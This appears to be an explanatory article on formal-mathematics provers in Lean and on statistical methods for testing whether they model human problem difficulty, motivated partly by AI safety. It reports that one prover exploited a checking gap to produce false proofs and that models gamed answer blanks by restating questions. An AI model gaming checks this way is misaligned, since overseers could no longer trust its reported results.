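# Testing whether formal-mathematics provers internally model human difficulty and reasoning

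## Formal provers and the question of what they know about people

A formal prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a language that lets a program check every step. Most current provers write in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software that tracks what a proof has established and what remains to be proved). The best provers now solve nearly all past problems from the Putnam, the North American undergraduate mathematics competition, and have settled a handful of open mathematical questions.

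Provers learn largely from proof libraries, contest problems and web pages about mathematics. This material also reflects the people who wrote it, who chose which lemmas to name and which problems suited schoolchildren or doctoral students. A prover might therefore have learned something about people, such as which problems they find hard or how they tend to approach them. It might also have learned very little about them, since a proof checker accepts correct proofs whether or not any human could have found them. Researchers can test which is closer to the truth, but the tests depend on details of how provers work.

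### A short proof in Lean

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) includes a proof that its small open-source prover found during training. The version below has a shorter name and a different variable letter.

```lean
theorem factor (z : ℂ) :
    z ^ 2 + 49 = (z + 7 * Complex.I) * (z + -7 * Complex.I) := by
  rw [← sub_eq_zero]
  ring_nf
  norm_num
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement to be proved, which is that z² + 49 equals (z + 7i)(z − 7i) for every complex number z. The word `by` opens the proof, and each of the three lines under it is a tactic, a command that transforms what still needs proof. Lean users call each remaining item a goal, which consists of a target and the hypotheses available for proving it.

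The proof starts with one goal, the statement itself. The first tactic moves everything to one side, giving z² + 49 − (z + 7i)(z − 7i) = 0. The second multiplies out and collects terms. It treats i as an unknown symbol, so the terms in z cancel and 49 + 49i² = 0 remains. The third simplifies numerical expressions using standard rules, including i² = −1. This closes the goal, and since no others remain, the proof is complete.

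The tactics build a single formal object, with a hole for every open goal. The checker, which Lean users call the kernel, then verifies that the finished object is a proof of the statement. This check does not depend on how the proof was found. Skipping it can let false proofs through. Kripner and Straka at first used a tool that ran tactics without passing each result to the kernel, and their prover exploited the gap to produce 12 false proofs of contest problems.

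The kernel also cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, describe a prover that disproved the Poincaré conjecture as stated in a public collection of formal problems, because the Lean translation was missing a hypothesis.

The name `sub_eq_zero` in the first tactic refers to a lemma in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) reports that Mathlib contains over 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions from more than 770 contributors. Almost every prover trains on Mathlib or calls its lemmas, so even a prover that discovers all its own proofs uses definitions and lemmas that people selected.

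### Searching for a proof

NanoProof's first version of the proof above had thirty tactics, most of which moved terms back and forth, and a pruning routine cut it to three. This is typical of search-based provers, which build a proof one tactic at a time and try many dead ends along the way. The best-known is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes it as an agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

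The search starts from the statement. A neural network, called the policy network, reads the current goal as text and proposes tactics, six at a time in AlphaProof's case. Lean runs each tactic, so the network never has to predict what it will do. Tactics that cause errors are dropped, and the rest lead to new proof states. A value network (in practice usually a second output of the same network) then scores each new state by estimating how many more tactics the proof needs.

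Some tactics split a goal into several. To prove that a product of two natural numbers is zero exactly when one of them is, a prover can split each number into the cases "zero" and "successor of something", which yields four goals. All four must be proved, whereas only one of the tactics tried on a given goal has to succeed. The search tree therefore alternates between these two kinds of branching, and researchers call it an AND–OR tree. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an open system modeled on AlphaProof, sets the estimated difficulty of a split to that of its hardest unfinished part rather than the sum of the parts, so the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest.

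To choose which tactic to follow up next, the system computes a score for each candidate. In slightly simplified notation, the rule that Wang and colleagues use is

$$\text{score} = \gamma^{d} + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $d$ is the estimated number of tactics still needed after this one, $P$ is the probability the policy network gave the tactic, $N$ counts visits to the current state and $n$ counts visits to this particular continuation. The factor $c$ grows slowly with $N$. The first term favours states that look close to the end of a proof. With γ at 0.99, AlphaProof's published setting, a state five tactics from the end contributes 0.95 and a state fifty tactics away contributes 0.61. The second term favours tactics that the policy network rated highly and the search has so far neglected. After each visit the new estimates travel back up the tree and change the scores there,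 and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

When every goal is closed, the kernel checks the proof. If the proof passes, the system stores each state in it as training data, along with the tactic that worked and the number of steps that remained. Training on these records improves both networks, which improves the search and lets it prove theorems that were previously out of range, all without human grading.

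"Steps remaining" is an imperfect measure of difficulty because a tactic can be a trivial rewrite or a call to a powerful automatic solver, and the standard count treats each as one step. Wang and colleagues found that with more reinforcement learning, their prover finished proofs in fewer tactics but did more work in each one, so the amount of work a step represents changes during training.

### AlphaProof's design and training

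AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, according to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, give 30 billion, which looks like a tenfold error. An encoder reads the proof state and a decoder writes tactics. The value estimate falls into one of 64 bins.

DeepMind first trained the network on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. The supplement lists 3 million training steps of 4,096 sequences each, which would be about fifty passes over the text if the sequences were full. DeepMind then fine-tuned the network on 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic a human author used there. This stage lasted only 500 steps and taught the network to imitate the tactic choices of Mathlib's contributors.

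Reinforcement learning came next, and it needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean. DeepMind produced them by autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements. DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a fine-tuned version of Gemini, the company's language model, which translated around one million informal problems. Chen and Jiang put the resulting collection at about 80 million formal statements. Many of these must be mistranslations, but this does little harm because a mistranslated statement can usually still be proved or refuted. AlphaProof spent half its attempts trying to disprove the statement it was given.

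A scheduler selected which problems to attempt. Problems that the prover solved on some attempts but not others got full weight, problems it proved reliably got a thousandth of that, and problems it had disproved got none. The search budget started at 250 simulations per attempt and rose by 17 per cent after each failure, up to a cap of 16,000, reached after 27 failures. This curriculum follows prover difficulty, meaning how hard a problem is for this particular system, and the scheduler's published settings include no rating of how hard it would be for a person. A tenth of the training examples at this stage were still human data, drawn from the Mathlib pairs.

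When ordinary search failed on a problem, AlphaProof generated a large set of variants (simplified versions, generalizations, analogues) and ran the whole reinforcement-learning loop on them, so that the network adapted to that problem before returning to it. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. On number-theory problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved 38.6 per cent with two minutes of search on one of Google's TPU chips, 61.3 per cent with twelve TPU-hours, and 75.7 per cent with 500 TPU-days of test-time training per problem. A claim that AlphaProof "cannot solve" a problem therefore means little unless it specifies the amount of compute.

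All this took a lot of compute. Autoformalization used 100,000 TPU-days and the main reinforcement learning used 80,000, according to Kripner and Straka's tally of the reported figures.

AlphaProof's public test was the 2024 IMO. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas DeepMind's systems solved one problem in minutes and took up to three days on others.

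The supplement also prints several of AlphaProof's proofs, and the shortest shows how hard it is to judge whether a machine reasons as people do. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO asks for a proof of an inequality in four variables. AlphaProof first applies the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which any olympiad contestant would recognize. It then passes the rest to an automatic solver for nonlinear inequalities, with four identities about cubes as hints. A person could have written the first step, but the proof doesn't show the argument the solver uses to complete the second.

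### Other designs, and where provers stand in late 2026

A whole-proof prover is a language model, fine-tuned on Lean, that writes an entire proof in one pass instead of searching tactic by tactic, and has Lean check it only at the end. It doesn't see the goals along the way, so, as Kripner and Straka point out, it has to work out how each tactic changes the proof state. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the openly available provers of this type score below 15 per cent on PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past Putnam problems in Lean.

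Language-model agents have overtaken earlier formal provers. An agent is a general-purpose language model with access to tools, here Lean and a search engine for Mathlib. The h1 system of Moalla and colleagues is a very simple example. The model edits a Lean file, using the errors and open goals Lean returns, until it submits the file as finished. If the checker rejects the file, a second model call summarizes what worked and what failed, and the next round starts from that summary. The loop has no value network or prescribed search tree. One successful attempt lasted 95 hours, and one produced 7,124 lines of proof.

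Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, which Moalla and colleagues count as every solvable one. Using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, 90 of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and 78 of 100 research conjectures that already had informal solutions. It also settled eight of 236 targets listed as open. AlphaProof had solved 50 of the same 100 research conjectures, and h1 matched that score using a cheap open-weight model, for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem.

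Other systems combine an informal reasoner with a formal one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument for an open problem of Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, produced the Lean proof on 6 January 2026. The paper gives human readers a version of that proof in ordinary mathematics. Ju and colleagues paired two agents of their own to resolve a 2014 question in commutative algebra. They instructed the informal agent to use human working habits, such as trying toy examples when stuck and looking for counterexamples when a claim seems fragile. When an agent like this behaves in a recognizably human way, the most likely explanation is that its designers instructed it to.

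Small search-based provers are far behind. Wang and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model solves 79.9 per cent of miniF2F, an older set of mostly school-competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. It solves only 21 of 660 problems from an earlier snapshot of PutnamBench. NanoProof solves 50.8 per cent of miniF2F with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Kripner and Straka argue that nobody yet knows whether small models with search would perform worse than large language models given the same amount of computation.

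The weak systems may still be more useful to study. GPT-5.5 was trained on an enormous amount of text by and about people, and nobody seriously doubts that it holds information about what students find difficult. Whether provers trained on narrower data also hold it is an open question. AlphaProof is the obvious candidate, but DeepMind has released neither its code nor its training data. Wang and colleagues released their model's weights, but they started from Qwen3, a general language model, so their prover inherited whatever Qwen3 had learned. NanoProof was trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematics-related text and about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and everything about it is public. Strong provers also leave few failures to compare with human ones. When a system solves 670 of 672 problems, researchers have to look instead at how much computation it used before its first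 correct proof.

### Why anyone asks, and how to find out

The interest comes partly from AI safety. Some safety proposals call for systems that are highly capable in a technical field but have no human model, meaning no information that would let them predict how people think or act. The reasoning is that deceiving or manipulating people requires some ability to predict them. Formal mathematics looks like a good domain for such a system because its theorems are not about people and the training signal comes from a kernel rather than from human raters whose approval a system could learn to seek. If provers turn out to contain information about people anyway, formal mathematics excludes such information less well than it appears to. However, a system would need much more than information about which problems teenagers get wrong to manipulate anyone.

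The most direct test uses problems with known human solve rates, such as past olympiad problems, and checks whether a prover fails or uses the most computation on the ones where people score worst. Researchers can also train a small model, called a probe, to predict human solve rates from the prover's internal activations. A more demanding experiment compares two otherwise identical provers, one trained with human-written text and one without. Finally, people can read the proofs and judge whether they resemble human work, or measure the resemblance statistically. In all of these tests, agreement between prover and human is easy to over-interpret, because problems that need a long argument or an obscure lemma can be hard for any solver.

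## Separating mathematical hardness from human difficulty

Researchers need a measure of hardness that doesn't depend on people. Without one, they can't tell whether a prover has learned about people or only struggles with problems that are hard for any solver. The available measures are all rough, and controlling for a rough measure can produce a convincing false positive.

### Four claims about what a prover has learned

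The idea that a prover has learned about human difficulty could mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

- The prover's difficulty tracks mathematical hardness, meaning the work a problem demands for reasons that don't depend on human minds.
- The prover's difficulty tracks human-specific difficulty, the part of human difficulty that hardness doesn't explain.
- The prover represents human ways of reasoning, such as which lemmas people reach for and what they try first.
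- The prover represents people as thinkers, who know some things and not others and make predictable mistakes.

A prover with a limited budget fails more often when a proof takes more work to find, and so do people. Their failures should therefore correlate even if the prover has no information about people.

The correlation supports the claim about human-specific difficulty only if it remains after researchers control for mathematical hardness. The clearest evidence would be two problems that require the same work but that people find unequally hard. If the prover also struggles more with the one people find harder, something besides mathematical hardness links its difficulty to theirs, though not necessarily knowledge about people. School curricula and formal libraries may neglect the same topics, leaving students and provers equally short of practice. A whole-proof prover that loses track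 of a long list of hypotheses might also fail where a student does, without having learned anything from students.

Evidence that a prover represents human reasoning has to come from which proofs it finds. When a theorem has several proofs that are about equally hard to find, such a prover should favour the one people favour, even if it is roundabout. A copy trained without human proofs should lose this preference. If the theorem has only one short proof, finding the same proof as people is weak evidence, since any competent solver would find it. AlphaProof represents human reasoning in some sense by construction, since its training included imitating Mathlib's proofs. It is less clear how much of that imitation survived reinforcement learning, or whether it ever went beyond habits in choosing tactics.

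If a system represents people as thinkers, its predictions should change with the person. A student who has never met induction and a specialist from another field get stuck at different steps of a proof, and the system would need information that predicts both. Imitating Mathlib requires only the probability of each tactic given the goal, averaged over everyone who writes Lean. Researchers cannot query a prover about a particular student if it reads only Lean goals, so they would have to look for the person-specific information in its activations and check that altering it alters the output.

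The list is not a strict hierarchy. Comparing failures can support the claim about human-specific difficulty, but a null result doesn't rule out stored knowledge, especially in a system like h1 that rarely fails.

### Why some theorems are hard for any solver

Logic offers a theoretical reason to expect provers and people to share failures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argue that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. They treat proof discovery as a single problem with infinitely many instances, in each of which the task is to decide whether a given statement follows from given axioms. They argue that this problem captures a central goal of mathematics, that it is very hard by the standards of complexity theory, and that no computer anyone can build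 solves such problems in general.

The support for the middle step is strong. For any sound axiom system that includes basic arithmetic, no algorithm decides which statements are provable. A program can list every proof in order and stop when it reaches the right one, but if no proof exists it runs forever. Weaker systems help less than one might hope. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication does have a decision procedure. However, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that every such procedure needs more than

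$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps on some statement of length $n$, for a fixed constant $c$ and every sufficiently large $n$. When $cn$ goes from 5 to 6, this bound goes from about 4 billion steps to about 18 quintillion. Even the logic of "and", "or" and "not" belongs to a class of problems for which most computer scientists expect no fast general method.

These results describe the worst case, and the problems mathematicians work on may not be typical. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously and compare it to testing whether a number is prime, where numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 have long had a special, easier test. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) observes that mathematicians often assume a true claim has a good reason behind it, even though complexity theory suggests that a large number of theorems have only exponentially long proofs. If mathematicians are usually right about the claims they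 study, those claims are an unusual sample. Olympiad problems are even more unusual, since the people who set them already have a short solution.

Dean and Naibo also examined three open questions that computers had helped to settle. All three reduced to whether some finite object exists that a program can find and check, which suits exhaustive search. More recent results fit this pattern less well. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, cites an internal OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture is about how fast this number grows with $n$, so no single finite arrangement of points could refute it. Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, acknowledge that enough successes on the questions mathematicians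 care about could make their argument obsolete.

It already looks doubtful as a forecast. The underlying theorems still hold, and they guarantee that some statements are hard for every solver. But they don't identify those statements, so we can't use them to tell which of two olympiad problems is harder.

### Can a single theorem be hard?

Complexity theory measures how the computational resources needed to solve problems grow across an infinite family of them. For a single theorem, there is always a fast program that prints the proof.

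One alternative is to measure the theorem's logical form, for instance how many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate in it. Dean and Naibo point out that a theory that proves a statement also proves it equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, so if equivalent statements count as equally hard, every theorem is trivial. One could instead measure the statement as first written, or after obvious simplifications, but they find no settled way to choose. They call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements mathematicians are likely to formulate or care about, and they know of no systematic attempt at one.

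Proof length is another candidate measure of mathematical hardness, but it depends on the proof system. Logicians call the use of a lemma inside a proof a cut. Arana and Stafford (2023), in *On the difficulty of discovering mathematical proofs*, describe Richard Statman's result that some statements of propositional logic have exponentially longer proofs without cuts than with them. The shorter proof may still be harder to find, because someone has to think of the lemma. Arana and Stafford therefore distinguish the difficulty of checking a proof, which length measures, from the difficulty of discovering it. They examine one proposed measure of discovery difficulty, based on how tangled the proof's inferences are when drawn as a graph, and conclude that it fails. They think logicians have made rather little progress on formal measures of this kind.

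The library matters just as much. If Mathlib already contains a theorem, one tactic proves it, and if Mathlib contains the key lemma, a few tactics may be enough. Human mathematics works the same way. Arana and Stafford quote Leibniz, who praised his calculus for producing truths "without any effort of the imagination". Calculating areas that took Archimedes ingenuity is now a routine exercise, although the theorems haven't changed.

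Hardness is therefore always relative. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) builds this into its definition of "statistical provability", which is the probability that a particular prover reaches a verified proof within a fixed number of calls to the checker, averaged over a specified stream of problems. The same logic can look intractable on a stream of worst cases and manageable on one full of familiar definitions and proof patterns.

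For a simplified prover that always takes the step it scores highest, they bound how far its success rate can fall below the best possible rate:

$$\text{shortfall} \le 2\,\varepsilon L$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the prover's estimates of its chance of success, and $L$ is the average number of checker calls before it succeeds or runs out of budget. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and $L$ at 20, the shortfall is at most 40 percentage points. Longer proofs tend to raise $L$, and the difficulty this adds is ordinary hardness. But $\varepsilon$ rises when the training data contains few similar problems, so a problem can also be difficult for a prover for that reason alone.

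A study can still define hardness relative to a stated proof system, library and set of tactics. This is enough to compare problems if their ranking changes little when researchers vary those choices. If adding one lemma to the library moves a problem from the hardest tenth to the middle, its original rank mostly reflected a gap in the library.

### Four ways to approximate hardness

The length of the shortest known formal proof is the easiest measure of mathematical hardness to obtain. It is only an upper limit on the minimum length, since a shorter proof may exist. For example, *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) includes a proof by its prover, Minimo, whose main case takes 12 steps, compared with 7 in the paper's own proof. Automated tactics also distort the count.

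The bigger problem is that a proof's length can be unrelated to how hard the proof is to find. In 2016 a general-purpose logic solver proved that if each whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in the same colour. The proof takes up more than 200 terabytes. Measured by length, this is one of the hardest theorems ever proved, but the solver used no special insight into the problem. Hard olympiad problems, by contrast, usually have short proofs that few people find.

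Search effort, the number of proof states a prover examines before finding a proof, is a closer measure of mathematical hardness. An unguided search that tries six tactics per state could examine around 6¹⁰, or 60 million, states to find a ten-step proof, so it makes sense to compare logarithms. A good policy network greatly reduces this number, but if the network learned from Mathlib, the count partly reflects human habits. A failed search shows only that the prover needed to examine more states than the search limit allowed, but dropping failed searches would remove the hardest problems from the study.

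A prover trained without human data avoids this contamination. Minimo starts from axioms and generates its own practice problems, so its failures can't reflect human proofs. People still choose the axioms and test problems, but the main obstacle is that Minimo is very weak. Poesia and colleagues tested it on textbook logic and ten levels of a game that teaches beginners Lean. Only the final version of the arithmetic prover could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1. A prover at this level would fail every olympiad problem, giving them all the same score, so it couldn't be used to control for mathematical hardness. Its measure of difficulty may also be peculiar, because during training it produced harder conjectures mostly by making them longer and more cluttered.

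The remaining option is to take a proof that already exists and calculate how likely such a prover would be to produce it. If the proof applies actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_k$, its difficulty is

$$-\log \pi(\text{proof}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives each action. A five-step proof with probability 0.5 at every step has a 1 in 32 chance overall. A twelve-step proof with probability 0.8 at every step has about a 1 in 15 chance, so this measure rates the longer proof as easier. Poesia and colleagues found that Minimo's search reached likelier proofs in fewer iterations, which suggests that likelihood is a reasonable stand-in for search effort. It also gives a graded score to problems the prover can't solve.

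However, likelihood is measured for a particular proof, not for the theorem itself. If the only available human proof takes an unusual route, the theorem will look harder than it is. Scoring several proofs and keeping the most likely one reduces this error. Training the prover also changes the scores, so a study has to use the same version throughout.

Likelihood under a prover trained without human data would probably be the best of these measures for contest problems, but Minimo can't yet provide it. Minimo has no library of lemmas, so someone would first have to expand each proof down to the axioms, which could make the proof exponentially longer. For now, studies of olympiad problems have to rely mostly on proof length and search effort, and human choices influence both.

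Other structural measures may have the same flaw. Gangloff found that dependency height, the height of the stack of earlier results a Mathlib theorem rests on, predicts human judgement fairly well, even though it seems neutral. Within a subfield, a theorem that contributors had listed as a main result had the greater height in about 73 per cent of comparisons with an unlisted one. This may be because people value deep results, or because they build the library around results they already value.

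### How an imperfect measure creates a false finding

Researchers usually account for hardness with a partial correlation. They use the hardness measure to predict human difficulty and prover difficulty separately, then correlate the errors of the two predictions. Any correlation that remains is not necessarily human-specific.

Human difficulty and prover difficulty can correlate even if the prover doesn't model human difficulty. Suppose each correlates 0.8 with true hardness and they have no other connection, so the prover has no access to the difficulties specific to people. The two would still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

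Now let the hardness measure correlate 0.7 with true hardness, with errors unrelated to anything else. Its correlation with human difficulty is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and its correlation with prover difficulty is the same. Writing $D$ for human difficulty, $P$ for prover difficulty and $X$ for the measure, the partial correlation is

$$r_{DP\cdot X} = \frac{r_{DP} - r_{DX}\,r_{PX}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{DX}^2)(1 - r_{PX}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.56^2}{1 - 0.56^2} = \frac{0.3264}{0.6864} \approx 0.48$$

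Controlling for true hardness would have made the numerator 0.64 − 0.8² = 0. The imperfect measure captures only 0.7² = 49 per cent of the variation in hardness. The other 51 per cent remains in both sets of errors and keeps them correlated.

A significance test doesn't help. With 100 problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.48 runs from about 0.31 to 0.61, comfortably above zero. More problems would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. A better measure does help, but it has to be very good:

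| Measure's correlation with true hardness | False partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 |

Researchers cannot observe true hardness, so they cannot directly check which row applies to a given study. A partial correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 after controlling for proof length is therefore very weak evidence that a prover has learned anything about people.

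### Better controls

The simplest improvement is to average several measures of hardness. Averaging four that each correlate 0.7 with hardness, with unrelated errors, gives a combined measure that correlates about 0.89. This cuts the false partial correlation from 0.48 to 0.27. In practice, the errors tend to be correlated. A gap in the library, for example, lengthens both the proof and the search. If the errors of the four measures correlate at 0.5, the false partial correlation falls only to 0.41.

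A latent-variable model goes further by treating hardness as an unobserved quantity and estimating how well each measure tracks it. Suppose there are three measures, A, B and C, with unrelated errors. The correlation between any two is then the product of their correlations with hardness, so A's own correlation with hardness, $\lambda_A$, follows from

$$\lambda_A^2 = \frac{r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{r_{BC}}$$

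In the running example, each pair of measures correlates at 0.49, so the estimate of $\lambda_A$ is 0.7, which is correct. Human difficulty correlates at 0.56 with each measure, so its correlation with hardness must be 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8, and the same holds for prover difficulty. Hardness alone therefore predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between human and prover difficulty. This matches the correlation in the example, so the false finding disappears. If the observed correlation were 0.75, hardness would leave 0.11 unexplained, giving a partial correlation of 0.11 / 0.36, or about 0.31.

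The model's estimates depend heavily on its assumptions. If the measures' errors correlate at 0.5 and the model omits this correlation, it overestimates their reliability and produces a spurious partial correlation of 0.38.

The model can also miss a real effect. Suppose a human-specific component contributes to human difficulty with weight 0.5, to prover difficulty with weight 0.3, and to each hardness measure with weight 0.4, because people wrote the library behind all of them. Human and prover difficulty then correlate at 0.79, and controlling for true hardness would leave a partial correlation of 0.42. But the model treats everything the measures share as hardness, including the human component. This estimated hardness alone predicts a correlation of 0.80, which leaves no effect to detect.

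Gangloff faces a similar problem in separating what all groups of mathematicians find interesting from what only some do. A single shared set of preferences retains 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive signal for three kinds of selection in Mathlib. Gangloff warns that agreement within one mathematical culture doesn't make a judgement objective, and looks for agreement in other libraries and in informal papers too. The equivalent here is to include at least one hardness measure that depends as little as possible on human proofs, even if it is noisy.

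Researchers can also use matched pairs, comparing how the prover does on two problems that are equally hard mathematically but that people find unequally difficult. However, matching on a rough measure of hardness reintroduces the earlier error. In the running example, if two problems have identical scores on the 0.7 measure but differ by two standard deviations in human difficulty, their true hardness will differ by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. The prover will then do worse on the problem people find harder because that problem is mathematically harder, whether or not the prover models human difficulty.

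Constructing pairs that share a proof is safer. In one simple game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because the numbers can be arranged in a 3 × 3 magic square whose rows, columns and diagonals are exactly the winning triples. Most people find the number version much harder to play, but the proof that neither player can force a win is the same in both versions, apart from the labels.

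This pair would be useless for testing a strong prover, which could settle either version by checking every case. Useful pairs must be hard enough that the prover succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. A prover trained on human text may also do better on noughts and crosses because the vocabulary is familiar. Researchers can check this by replacing the names in both Lean statements with neutral ones and seeing whether the gap in performance disappears.

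## Comparing prover results with human solve rates

Contest problems suit this test because many people have attempted each one under the same rules. Researchers rank the problems by how hard they were for people and by how hard they are for a prover, then calculate how well the two rankings agree. They must then check whether any agreement remains after controlling for mathematical hardness.

The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on the measures used, and published results often lack the ones researchers would want for such a study.

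### Measuring how hard people find a problem

Scores on individual problems are the best measure of human difficulty. The International Mathematical Olympiad publishes every contestant's mark, from 0 to 7, on each of its six problems. A researcher can use the average mark or the share of contestants with full marks, but these can rank problems differently if one problem offers easy partial credit. Both also depend on exam conditions, including a problem's place on the paper, because a contestant who spends a whole session on the second problem never gets to the third.

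The Putnam has two sessions of six problems, A1 to A6 and B1 to B6, with each problem worth 10 points. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 110 out of 120 for 2025, an average of about 10 and a median of 2. With scores this low, the averages on the harder problems are all close to zero, so they barely show which of those problems are harder than others.

A problem's position on the exam is a common substitute for its human solve rate. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) write in *Ax-Prover* that problems are generally accepted to get harder from 1 to 6 within each session. Position is available for every year, but it has only six levels, and it reflects how hard the problem-setters expected each problem to be before anyone sat the exam.

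Other collections have coarser labels. miniF2F draws on textbook exercises, two American school competitions (the AMC and AIME), and the IMO, so a problem's source is a rough guide to its difficulty. Some newer sets have difficulty levels assigned by experts.

Solve rates from different contests aren't on the same scale, because IMO contestants are much stronger than the average entrant to a school competition. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's ability and problems' difficulty together:

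$$\Pr(\text{solves}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability and $d$ is the problem's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and someone one unit above has a 73 per cent chance. If enough people sat both contests, fitting the model puts all the problems on one scale. Without that overlap, it is safer to rank problems within each contest and combine the correlations afterwards.

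### Calculating the correlation

The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. It suits this test because nobody knows how a mark out of 7 should translate into hours of computation. For $n$ problems, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96 \times 1.03}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With 12 problems, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.75, which is too wide to be of much use. A study needs about 90 problems for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Problems from one exam also share setters and contestants, so a study that pools several exams should resample whole exams to calculate the interval.

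Leaked solutions can also distort the comparison, because solutions to well-known contests appear online soon after the exam. A prover that has memorized one only has to translate it into Lean, so the computation it needs reflects the difficulty of the translation more than that of the problem. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Discover and Prove* that miniF2F's source problems are public and that the developers of the models they tested have not released the training data, so nobody can rule out memorization. Some agents can also look things up during the attempt, such as AxProverBase, a simple baseline from *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) that searches the web for proof strategies. The safest test uses problems set after the model's training data ends, with web search turned off.

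### How formalization changes a problem

Many contest problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all real numbers x such that...". The Lean version often includes the answer, so the prover only has to write the proof. Liu and colleagues call this Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the Lean statement leaves the answer blank, and the prover has to fill it in before proving anything.

Liu and colleagues had experts rewrite the 244 miniF2F test problems so that a prover must find the answer itself in the roughly four-fifths that ask for one. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open whole-proof prover, proved 215 of the original versions but only 57 of the rewritten ones. When a general language model first worked out the answers in ordinary language, the combination proved 201 of the rewritten versions.

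Contestants have to find the answer, so a prover that is given it is doing a different task. The size of the difference varies between problems. Sometimes a few small cases suggest the answer but the proof is hard, and sometimes the proof is routine once someone has guessed the answer. Mixing the two kinds of problem therefore adds errors to the prover's ranking that an average correction won't remove.

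In Hard Mode, a prover can fill the blank by restating the question, for example by giving the solutions of an equation as "the numbers that satisfy the equation". That answer is true and easy to prove, but no contest jury would accept it. Liu and colleagues often saw their models do this and had to exclude the resulting proofs by hand.

Faulty translations also change difficulty. For a problem from the 1962 IMO, the miniF2F statement required a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, but not that everything in the range is a solution, so the prover had less to prove than the contestants. Liu and colleagues fixed about 15 errors in miniF2F and about 20 in FIMO, a set of 149 problems from IMO shortlists. Machine translations are faulty more often. In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked olympiad medallists to check translations that had already passed several automatic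 filters, and the medallists rejected 28 per cent.

A prover can fail because it writes Lean badly, even when the problem is stated perfectly. Kung and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 olympiad-style problems, with 128 attempts at each and no feedback from Lean. It solved 20 per cent of the easier half and 3.3 per cent of the harder half. Giving it a correct proof in ordinary language left both figures unchanged. Bad imports, such as references to outdated or non-existent library files, have nothing to do with how hard a problem is for people. Requena and colleagues found that they caused 56 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's, but about 1 per cent or less for two Claude models.

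Researchers could separate the two sources of difficulty by running the prover on each problem twice, once with a correct informal proof and once without. The compute it needs with the proof estimates how hard the argument is to write in Lean. The extra compute it needs without the proof is a better measure of how hard the argument is to find, which is what human scores mostly reflect.

### Success by human-assigned level

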